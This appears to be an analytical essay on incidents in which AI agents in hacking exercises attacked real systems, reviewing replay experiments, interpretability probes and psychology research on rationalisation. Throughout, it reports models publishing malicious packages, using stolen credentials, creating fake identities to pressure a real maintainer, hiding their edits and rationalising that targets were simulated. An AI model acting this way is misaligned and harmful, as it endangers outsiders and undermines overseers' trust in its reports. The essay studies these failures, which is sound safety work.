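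The experiment measured whether the model stopped, though, not what it believed. The result also has two possible explanations. Models may generally give more weight to whatever they read last, in which case any text after the reminder would weaken it. Or the content of those turns may matter, because they showed the model continuing the attack, which would make the transcript look like the work of an agent that had seen the rule and ignored it. Anthropic could separate these explanations by putting three harmless turns of the same length after the reminder. If the model then stopped 90% of the time, the misbehaviour in the original turns would explain why the reminder had less effect.

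### How a model's own text becomes evidence

The second explanation is that a language model learns to predict how a text continues. An agent's past actions are good evidence about what it will do next, so the model tends to write more of the same. Later training changes this tendency but doesn't fully remove it.

Models make more mistakes when their context already contains mistakes of their own, an effect called self-conditioning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* measured this by having models keep a running sum and replacing their earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the model was at the 100th turn, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The paper suggests that larger models may be no better protected because they are better at producing the likeliest continuation, which after a series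 of mistakes is another mistake. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites a related finding by Laban and colleagues that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation don't recover.

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not make more errors after a faulty history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted these models away from continuing the text and towards succeeding at the task. The software also deleted their earlier reasoning, so they approached each turn afresh. Ordinary models prompted to write out their steps still made more errors after a faulty history.

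Neither reason would protect an agent like Mythos 5 very well. If success means getting the flag, training for success gives the model no incentive to abandon a plan that may still work. The Qwen3 models never referred to their earlier answers in their reasoning, but an agent needs its earlier work to know what to do next.

### From a guess to a premise

Compaction should have a strong effect if a model's own text works this way, because it replaces most of that text at once. The two compactions in the Mythos 5 run were followed by jumps in opposite directions, so compaction doesn't simply strengthen the existing belief. The effect probably depends more on what the summary keeps.

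Suppose a model thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in a simulation, but writes in its summary that it is working on "the simulated internet". A second model that continues from the summary reads this as an established fact and is, say, 99.9% sure. Both then see three independent signs that they are on the real internet, each ten times more likely there than in a simulation. The first model's confidence that it is in a simulation falls to about 1%, while the second's falls only to about 50% because the summary left out the word "probably".

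This could be what happened at the first compaction, when acknowledgements of possible impact fell to almost nothing and stayed there. The second summary might have left out some of the arguments for a simulation, or included a detail that made the danger more obvious, since by then the model had used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. Anthropic reports the jumps but doesn't describe the summaries in its analysis, so these are guesses. Researchers could check them by swapping in summaries that differ only in whether they call the internet "simulated", "probably simulated" or "of unknown status", then asking the model the same question after each one.

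### Dissonance experiments on language models

Several researchers have run the classic experiments on models. In Barkett and colleagues' version of Staw's design, OpenAI's o4-mini did not escalate. After the first investment in a division had gone badly, the model gave that division $4.65 million of a new $20 million if it had made the investment itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. This small difference is the reverse of the one in people, who tend to give more when they made the first choice themselves.

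The model behaved very differently when the prompt cast it as a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. It gave the division 69% of the money on average. This is weak evidence of commitment, because the model had made no earlier decision. It was continuing a story about a man with obvious reasons to favour the division, including financial ones.

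*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, and notes that an earlier study by Pagliaro found weak to negligible effects in eight models. Bose also shows that classic experiments are hard to use on models because their training data describes them. In Solomon Asch's experiment on conformity, people often repeated a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never did this when the prompt presented the exercise as a routine task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes after first stating the right answer.

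In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) claim to have found cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked it to rate him. They told it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge, but its ratings still moved strongly towards the position it had argued. In a second study of 900 runs, the ratings moved further when the researchers told the model it could freely choose which essay to write, while adding that one kind would be more useful to them. They suggest that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self, though they don't claim that it is conscious.

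They accept that ordinary text prediction could explain part of this, because a positive essay makes further positive text more likely. By their own figures, that part is large, since the shift when the model had no choice was about three quarters the size of the shift when it had one. The effects also look much larger than those in human studies, but researchers usually express such effects relative to how much individuals vary. Repeated runs of one model probably vary less than a group of people, which would make the same shift look bigger.

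*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a commentary by Cummins and colleagues, reports that a positive or negative essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. If so, the model was responding to the essay's content and had no conflict of its own to resolve. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidate the commentary's evidence.

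The effect of choice is still the best evidence for Lehr and colleagues' view, since the critics' result about authorship doesn't explain it. Lehr and colleagues also checked that the freely chosen essays were not simply better. But choice had no effect on the students in the 39-laboratory study, the largest test so far, so GPT-4o behaved more like the participants described in textbooks. It may have learned the expected result from the many descriptions in its training data, especially as Lehr and colleagues used the standard wording from human experiments. Alternatively, "you can freely choose" may change what the essay implies about its writer. A person who chooses to praise Putin probably likes him more than one who was told to, and a model that predicts what such a person would say next should rate Putin higher.

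### Is a need for consistency necessary?

Self-conditioning can explain most of the Mythos 5 results without assuming the model has anything like a need for consistency. It predicts that the model's own turns will weaken a reminder, that a belief will become more fixed as the model repeats it, and that replacing the text can suddenly change the answers. The model's habit of lowering its risk estimate when challenged also fits this explanation.

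Self-conditioning can't be the whole explanation, because the same text affects different models differently. Anthropic gave eight of its other models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays. All the others held back more often, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did so every time. Self-conditioning also doesn't explain why the model started calling the internet simulated. Explaining that requires the false statement in the prompt, and probably something in the model's training.

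Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 were each the most willing of the models compared to continue their own attack. This could be a sign of attachment to their own past actions. But Anthropic chose these transcripts because the original model had gone ahead, so that model was always likely to be the most willing to continue.

A fairer test would keep the model the same and change who appears to have acted. Researchers could show Mythos 5 its own transcript in one version and, in the other, present the same commands, results and comments as the log of a different agent whose work it is taking over. If the model acknowledged the danger equally rarely in both, the content of the text would be enough to explain its answers. If it judged the other agent's situation much more accurately, apparent authorship would be affecting its judgement. Even that wouldn't prove a need for consistency, because the model has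 also learned from human writing that people tend to stand by what they have done, and it could be imitating them.

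## Whether the stated reasons drive the actions

If a model's past actions can change what it writes about its situation, what it writes may have little influence on what it does next. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its nearly 1,900 actions, and it kept attacking. The belief that it was in a simulation may have caused the attack, in which case correcting that belief should have stopped the model. But the model might have attacked even without that belief. Training a model to judge evidence better will prevent attacks only if its conclusions affect its actions.

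### How people explain their choices

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against trusting people's accounts of their own reasons. In one study, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. When the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

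Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their behaviour and instead infer a plausible cause from general ideas about why people do things, much as an onlooker would.

The shoppers' answers can be read in other ways. *Stranger than Fiction* describes three imaginary shoppers who each say they picked the brightest pair. Sylvia's pair looked brighter to her because of where it lay, so she is right about why she chose it, even though it wasn't actually brighter. Roberto doesn't know what influenced him, so he makes up an explanation and believes it. Swati takes the question as a request to justify her choice, so she looks for something good to say about the pair without trying to recall why she chose it. Because all three give the same answer, a researcher can't tell from the answer alone which of these cases applies to a real shopper.

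Nisbett and Wilson's claim was also narrower than people often assume. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that they thought people are often wrong about why they do something but know much better than observers what they are feeling, planning or paying attention to.

More recent work suggests that people have some insight into causes too. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people made everyday choices, such as which home to rent, and described how they had weighed the options more accurately than observers did. But the observers did fairly well, so much of this accuracy may not require introspection, and the people choosing could also have drawn on memories of similar choices. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* describes this as a general problem for such experiments, because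 an accurate report may come from a good theory about oneself rather than from introspection.

### Reasons for choices people never made

The most extreme cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In an experiment described in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to his right hemisphere. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, which the speaking half of his brain had not seen. When the experimenter asked about his choices, he replied without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. When researchers showed the words "stand up" to the same patient's right hemisphere, he stood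 up and explained that he had needed to stretch, according to *A little history goes a long way*.

*Reason and less* warns against treating ordinary people as milder versions of these patients. An employer may not realise that a job candidate's looks influenced him, but he also assessed the qualifications he cites, so his stated reason is part of the cause of his decision. The patient's explanation about the chicken shed played no part in his choice of the shovel.

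In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people with intact brains to give false explanations for their choices. They showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen, and they explained their choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* recounts that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. Otherwise, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

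This effect, called choice blindness, has held up well. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a detection rate of 16.9% in a computerised version run in Singapore. People noticed more swaps if they were sure of their choice or had already caught one. Explaining the false choice made them like that face more for a few minutes, though not for days. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, researchers have compared the language of true and false explanations, including how certain, specific and emotional they were, and found no significant difference.

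*Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents measurements of participants' pupils as evidence that they sometimes detect a swap without mentioning it.

### Reasoning that comes before the action

In all these experiments, people gave their reasons after they had chosen, so the reasons can't have caused the choice. The model also answers Anthropic's follow-up questions after it has acted. A chain of thought comes before the action, so it could be a cause, and researchers can test this by changing it and checking whether the action changes too.

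In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether chains of thought are faithful, and it closely resembles the stocking study. They gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then tended to pick A on new questions and wrote explanations that defended A without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found something similar without planting a bias. When asked whether one thing was larger than another, and separately whether the second was larger than the first, models sometimes said yes to both questions and argued for each answer. These arguments are rationalisations even though they come before the answer, because the model was already leaning towards yes when it began to write.

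Some of a model's written reasoning may not affect its answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal influence on the answers to maths questions. Removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct reasoning with irrelevant text and saw no loss on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati, a computer scientist, compares a chain of thought to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, and thinks his company's models reason as a human would.

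Both descriptions can be true of the same model. Boppana and colleagues found performative reasoning mainly on easy questions. When they cut off DeepSeek R1 on general-knowledge questions as soon as a probe was 95% confident of the answer, the model wrote 68% less and kept about 97% of its accuracy. On hard science questions, the same method shortened the output by only 33%, which suggests that the model needed more of what it wrote.

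They also looked at moments when a model writes "Wait" or "Aha". These were twice as common in responses where the probe's confidence in the answer was low, but an individual "Wait" did not reliably coincide with a shift in the probe's output. Mythos 5 may likewise have been uncertain in general, without any internal shift at the moment it wrote that PyPI's bot protection smelled like the real internet.

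Boppana and colleagues stress that they are not accusing models of deception. Training rewards correct answers, so the text only has to be useful to the model, not informative to a reader.

Training can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative, because a model whose reward depends on its reasoning can learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research does not list Mythos 5 among the affected models.

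Most of these experiments used exam questions that a model may be able to answer without writing anything down. Mythos 5 could hardly have carried out an attack of well over a thousand actions that way. It had to keep track of which email providers had refused it and what the package was called, so those parts of its text almost certainly influenced what it did. Its remark that the internet was simulated may not have, because the plan would have worked just as well without it. Knowing whether chains of thought are faithful in general therefore doesn't settle whether this particular belief affected its actions.

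### Changing the evidence for Mythos 5

Anthropic tested this more directly in its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It replayed the Mythos 5 run from action 58, when the model was exploring the systems it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. Before each replay, Anthropic edited or added a tool output so that details such as certificates made the internet look more real or more obviously simulated. The model then continued for five turns.

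| | Simulation cues | No added cues | Realism cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes that the target may be real (action 67) | Almost never | About 11% | 88% |
| Acts outside the sandbox (action 67) | About 45% | About 45% | About 45% |
| When asked afterwards, admits possible real-world impact (both points combined) | 3% | 10% | 17% |

In replays from action 58, the model acted outside the sandbox roughly 74% to 89% of the time, with no clear difference between the conditions. This is less troubling because the model had not yet done anything harmful and could reasonably keep exploring a network whether or not it was real.

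The result at action 67 looks much worse. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose eightfold, but its behaviour stayed the same. In one replay, it wrote that the package index was either real or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

But a model could write that a target may be real even if its estimate of that probability had risen only from 1% to 10%. The last row of the table suggests that something like this happened. Even with realism cues, only 17% of answers admitted a possible real-world impact, and the uncertainty around that figure overlaps with the uncertainty around the 10% without cues. The cues made the model much more likely to mention that the target might be real, but they may not have made it much more likely to believe it.

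Anthropic then added one line to a tool output stating that the address was a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica. With that line in place, the model never tried to upload the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

This is hard to explain if the model's talk of simulation had no effect on its actions. A model that didn't care whether PyPI was real would have had no reason to look for a simulated one. A better explanation is that the model's belief did affect its actions, but only past a very high threshold. Suppose it attacks unless it is at least 90% sure the target is real. Evidence that raises its estimate from 5% to 40% will then change what it writes but not what it does. In the earlier example that weighed harm to a real company against finishing the exercise, the right threshold was about 1%.

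The explicit line may also have worked more as an instruction than as evidence. Telling a model that a host is not part of the practice network comes close to telling it to leave the host alone. To test this, researchers could add evidence in small steps and, at each step, ask separate copies of the model how likely the host is to be outside the practice network. If the model acts on a probability threshold, attacks should drop sharply once the estimate passes it, however the evidence is worded. If the model was obeying an implied instruction, the wording should matter more than the probability.

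### Writing the research model's conclusion for it

With the research model, Anthropic changed the conclusion itself by going back to action 1,238, where the model had recognised a real company and stopped, and writing the start of its next passage of reasoning. The model then continued for up to ten turns.

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
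| Company's name or other details made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning starts by saying that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning starts with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning starts by saying that the situation is real | 100% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both include the effect of interfering with the model's reasoning at all. The two 0% results add little evidence, because the model so rarely backed off to begin with.

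So a statement in the research model's reasoning can determine what it does. The model continued from a conclusion it had not reached, much like a participant in the choice-blindness experiment who is handed the wrong photograph. The participant had already made a choice, but the model had not, and the conclusion determined what it chose.

In the table's unedited replays, the model had the company's real name in its context and still nearly always carried on. When its reasoning stated that the situation was real, the model always stopped. This suggests that it would have acted on the right conclusion but seldom reached it firmly enough on its own.

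The research model and Mythos 5 may be more alike in how much they act on what they write than they look from the headline numbers, because Anthropic tested them differently. It gave the research model a finished conclusion, but gave Mythos 5 new evidence, which the model could interpret as it liked. The closest thing to a finished conclusion in the Mythos 5 experiments was the line about the live host, which also stopped the original plan every time. The September report includes no experiment in which Anthropic wrote "this is the real PyPI" into Mythos 5's reasoning at action 67, which would compare the two models more directly.

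Opus 4.7 fits the same pattern, since evidence about permission changed its behaviour and evidence about realism, which it had already accepted, did not.

### Reading the activations

Anthropic also used two tools to look in the models' activations for signs of doubt about what they wrote. One, the template lens (T-lens), measures how closely the activations at one point in a text resemble the average activations just before a given word, such as "perhaps", in a large collection of text. A close match suggests that the model is representing something like that word, even if it writes something else.

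The other tool is a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. An autoencoder learns to compress data and then rebuild it from the compressed form. An NLA compresses activations into a paragraph of ordinary language, which researchers can read as a description of what the activations contain.

In sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated without hedging, the T-lens found raised levels of words like "probably" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of other text. This could reflect unspoken doubt about the simulation, but the difference is small, and a model in the middle of an attack could be unsure about other things, such as whether its next command will work.

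In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the NLA description indicated that something was real. Anthropic excluded cases in which the nearby text contained the word "real" or questioned whether the environment was real, because the tool might have picked up the idea from that text. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA description said that a real Stripe page had loaded.

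"Real" doesn't always mean "not simulated", though. Someone testing a website on a practice network might say that a real checkout page had loaded when they had expected an error message. A cryptocurrency wallet described as "real, funded, and completely unauthenticated" could likewise be part of a simulation. Another of Anthropic's examples is harder to explain this way, because the network itself was described as real and the browser as able to reach outside addresses.

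The 19% also lacks a baseline. Anthropic does not report how often NLA descriptions of Mythos 5 used "real" when the model was working in an actual simulation. If they used it just as often there, the 19% would not be evidence of hidden doubt.

NLA descriptions of the models' answers to follow-up questions sometimes used the language of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic counted an answer only if at least three of five NLA runs used such language at ten or more tokens. By that standard, it found rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic offers a benign reading of this result, which is that the descriptions may simply summarise the text without revealing why the model wrote it. The model was in fact arguing that its environment was simulated, and it would probably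 have continued its attack afterwards.

Of the research model's 210 answers, ten showed signs of rationalisation. Anthropic compared these with answers in which the model admitted that its targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable sign of rationalisation there. But those answers contain no argument for continuing, so the benign reading predicts the same result. A better comparison would be with a model that is in a simulation and correctly argues that it may continue. If the NLA output also showed signs of rationalisation in that case, they would not be evidence of bad faith.

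Anthropic also found one point in the research model's original run where NLA descriptions consistently suggested rationalisation. At that point, the model had established that its internet access was real and was looking for reasons to carry on. Elsewhere in the run's reasoning, the tools gave no sign that the model secretly believed its environment was real.

Anthropic calls all this evidence weak, mainly because of the tools. NLAs are used to detect made-up explanations, but they can also confabulate, producing fluent descriptions that the activations don't support. The T-lens avoids this problem but gives only scores for single words, which are hard to interpret. Anthropic takes the evidence more seriously when both tools point to the same concept, but says it still trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers more in practice because researchers have more experience with them.

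Even a reliable reading of the model's internal state would not show what caused its actions. A model could represent the possibility that the internet is real without using it in any decision. To find out, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken that representation and see whether the attack continued. Anthropic's September report describes no such experiment.

Later auditors at least examined whether the reasons drive the actions. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 used interpretability tools to score each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model knew it was being tested. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or more, meaning that the readings connected this awareness to a specific choice. But the scores came from a judge reviewing the evidence, not from changing the model's internal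 state. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

### Did Mythos 5 know?

The disagreement over what Mythos 5 knew is about how these results fit together. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed among themselves about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's own account.

Anthropic's original view, that Mythos 5 was sincerely mistaken, explains why the model dropped its plan when a tool output explicitly showed that the host was live. It also explains why the model wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, and why it never tried to hide what it was doing. But a sincere and careful model should have changed course as the evidence accumulated, or at least tested its belief before publishing malware.

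The opposite view is that the model knew the internet was real and wrote otherwise. Anthropic leans toward this view, saying the model's actions were "consistent with the model knowing this". But they were also consistent with the model not knowing it, since it acted much the same whether the cues suggested the internet was real or not. The more specific evidence is the "real" signal in the activations and the model's greater readiness in private notes to admit possible harm, but both have innocent explanations. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning.

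Anthropic also infers from Mythos 5's contradictory answers under questioning that at least one of them didn't honestly report what it believed. That follows only if the model had a settled belief to report. Someone unsure how many sweets are in a jar could honestly guess 300, then 250 when asked again.

Mythos 5 may have acted on a working assumption that everything it reached belonged to the exercise. On this account, it had no settled belief about whether the internet was real, and it produced an opinion when something in the text prompted one. This would explain why its answers varied so much with the question, and why cues changed its remarks without changing its plan. It would also explain why a flat statement in a tool output had such a large effect, because that statement contradicted the assumption in terms the model couldn't reinterpret. The experiments fit this account better than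 they fit either sincere belief or concealed knowledge. The UK AISI replays fit it less well, because Mythos 5 kept attacking a maintainer whom it called a real person when asked, so having a clear answer available did not stop it.

The model's conduct can be judged without settling what it knew. Criminal law in many countries distinguishes knowingly causing harm from knowingly taking a serious risk of it, but holds people responsible for both. At action 81, Mythos 5 gave a 5% chance that the target was real, which is still a serious risk to take with malware that strangers could install. Anthropic also calls the model's assessment of its situation negligent.

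## How far the pattern repeats in other tests and other models

The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents wrongly told the models that they were offline, so the models' talk of simulations could be a result of that error. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 makes that less likely. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute deliberately gave its models internet access so that they could download tools. The standing instructions, which Järviniemi and colleagues have published, told the model that it was in a capture-the-flag competition, but not that it was offline or that the internet was simulated.

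AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Without that help, fewer runs might have included unsanctioned actions.

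In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

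In September, Anthropic found that agents in its own incidents hadn't tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, which pointed towards an honest mistake. Agents in AISI's tests did both. But a model that thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise would have had little reason not to deceive them, so the deception doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 knew it was dealing with a person. AISI called its early evidence on this mixed.

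The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models to use more creative and rule-breaking methods. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

Anthropic published its assessment of the incident on 23 October, the same day as the institute's investigation. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarizes Anthropic's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty. Both investigations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two teams discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

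### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the worst run with ten models, including Mythos 5. In Mythos 5's summary, they first replaced the words that described real people as characters. They then added up to 16 clarifications about the maintainer, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 kept attacking however many they added.

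They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. Each run lasted up to 50 turns and used simulated tools. In separate copies, they asked about the maintainer directly. The ten models continued the attack in 42% of runs overall, counting any run in which a model prepared, attempted or completed a harmful step.

Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change when its answers did. In the main comparison, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked under conditions in which they said real people would be harmed. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked.

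The size of this gap depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly attacked people they called real. The other three models may have accepted that somebody could get hurt while doubting that the maintainer was a person.

The summary may also have encouraged the models to continue. Even with all 16 clarifications, it listed the attack among the next steps, though with a note that the attack would not help reach the flag. The model was therefore reading a plan in what looked like its own notes, alongside facts that made the plan wrong. To learn whether Mythos 5 would choose the attack again, researchers would have to keep the facts in the summary and remove the plan.

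Prohibiting the attack worked much better than only stating the facts. When the researchers added a section to the summary that called the maintainers real outsiders and told the model not to attack them, Mythos 5 continued the attack in three of 25 runs. Opus 4.7 had responded similarly in Anthropic's experiments, where evidence that a company was real changed almost nothing but a prohibition stopped the model. Three failures in 25 is still a lot for a direct prohibition, although an instruction in a summary carries less authority than one in the prompt.

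Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model more often said that the maintainer was simulated. Opus 5, which judged the tool outputs without seeing the model's reasoning, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six and evidence for a link in one. So the model's stated belief mostly moved against the evidence while it acted. This is better evidence that acting changes a model's judgement than the falling estimates in the PyPI run, where the steps also varied in how dangerous they were. But it comes from one scenario, and the judge was a Claude model.

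### What made a justification invalid

The researchers asked the models whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 arguments from the answers that they considered clearly invalid. All 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The table shows some of the most common ones, with rates that appear to be for Mythos 5.

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
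|---|---|---|
| The project contains an instruction file for Claude | 90% | Human developers who use Claude to write code have such files too |
| Machines in the exercise had looked up common web services | 86% | Nothing tied those look-ups to this maintainer |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many real developers mention them |
| The profile or project page invites contributions | 49% | Real developers commonly do this |
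| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | This assumes that the attack was the intended solution |
| The project matches the theme of the exercise | 21% | The model had searched for projects on that theme |
| A real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider | 17% | This also assumes that the attack was intended |

Most of these observations are about as likely with a real maintainer as with a staged one, so they should hardly change anyone's belief about which it is. The match with the theme is poor evidence of staging because the model found it by searching, and a search for projects about ships on a huge site will find one whether or not anybody planted it.

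The argument about authorisation is the oddest because it uses an ethical rule to justify breaking that rule. The model reasoned that no responsible organiser would send it to attack a stranger, so its target could not be a stranger. It should have concluded from the same premise that attacking this person was probably not the solution.

Some of the verdicts are a little strict, because two items on the list, the small number of downloads and the speed with which the maintainer approved their own changes, might be slightly more likely in a staged project than in a busy real one. But such slight evidence could not justify the confidence in Mythos 5's answers. In another experiment, models investigated the maintainer for several turns before reporting a conclusion. Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated every time, while the other models said "real" in most runs.

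Järviniemi and colleagues take the one-sidedness of the bad arguments as a sign of motivated reasoning. But their design partly builds in this result, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments would therefore tend to support the wrong answer. A fairer test would use a staged maintainer and, as in the reversed-rules experiment, make "real" the convenient answer.

### Starting an attack and continuing one

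A single replayed incident can't show how often models do such things elsewhere, so the researchers generated 100 simulated exercises. In each, the model received a target and a summary of long, fruitless work, such as 19 hours spent on one machine without getting in. The researchers tested whether it would turn to attacking people outside the exercise, such as the maintainers of public software. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

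| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
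| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it ran into or expected technical problems. A more capable version with the same tendencies might have attacked. Opus 4.8's rate is probably an underestimate, since it ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs. It had created a fake identity in 27% of them.

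Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack here, but they often continued Mythos 5's attack when they took over its transcript in the replays. By that point, the false accounts already existed and the first malicious message was public. This fits the momentum effect that Anthropic found, in which a reminder about scope worked less well after a few turns of misconduct. The models may also have continued the attack because the replays came from a real transcript, which probably looked less like a test of their conduct.

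Models often attacked without mentioning possible real-world harm. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned such harm in 40% of the runs in which it attacked, the lowest figure of any model, while GPT-6 Astra's did so in 99%. In the replays of the incident, the figure ranged from 11% to 57% across models. A model may talk itself out of a concern, as Mythos 5 did when it noticed a real user in a discussion and decided that the set-up was "presumably staged", but in many runs models never wrote down a concern in the first place.

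### When the model is right that nothing is real

Anthropic also recreated the PyPI scenario and other recent incidents as simulated tests. In the capture-the-flag version, where the only solution was outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, far more often than in AISI's 100 exercises. The two tests used different scenarios and definitions of harm, so neither gives a general rate for these models.

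In Anthropic's replication, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. To predict what Opus 5 would do on real systems, you also need to know how often it would mistake them for a simulation.

Suppose that a model causes harm only when it believes it is in a simulation, and that it is equally willing to do so whether or not the belief is true. Let *s* be how often it calls a simulated environment simulated, and *r* how often it calls a real one simulated. Then

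harm rate on real systems = harm rate in the replication × r ÷ s.

If Opus 5 says "simulated" as often on real systems as it did in the replication, its rate on real systems would be 30%. If it says so a tenth as often, the rate would be 3%. The replication gives no value for *r*, the ratio of the real-system rate to the replication rate.

There is some evidence for Mythos 5, which dealt with the real internet for days in July and called most of it simulated. But the formula's first assumption is doubtful for this model, because it kept attacking a maintainer whom it described as real when asked. Its true rate could be higher than the formula suggests. Nobody has published a comparable accident involving Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, so we can only guess how they would read the same evidence.

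This problem affects AISI's exercises less because most models in them described the internet services as real more often than simulated. The services were in fact simulated, but an attack on a service the model thinks is real can't be excused as play-acting. GPT-6 Astra is the exception. It stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. Astra's attacks still violated its instructions, but its 32% attack rate is a poor guide to what it would do to real people.

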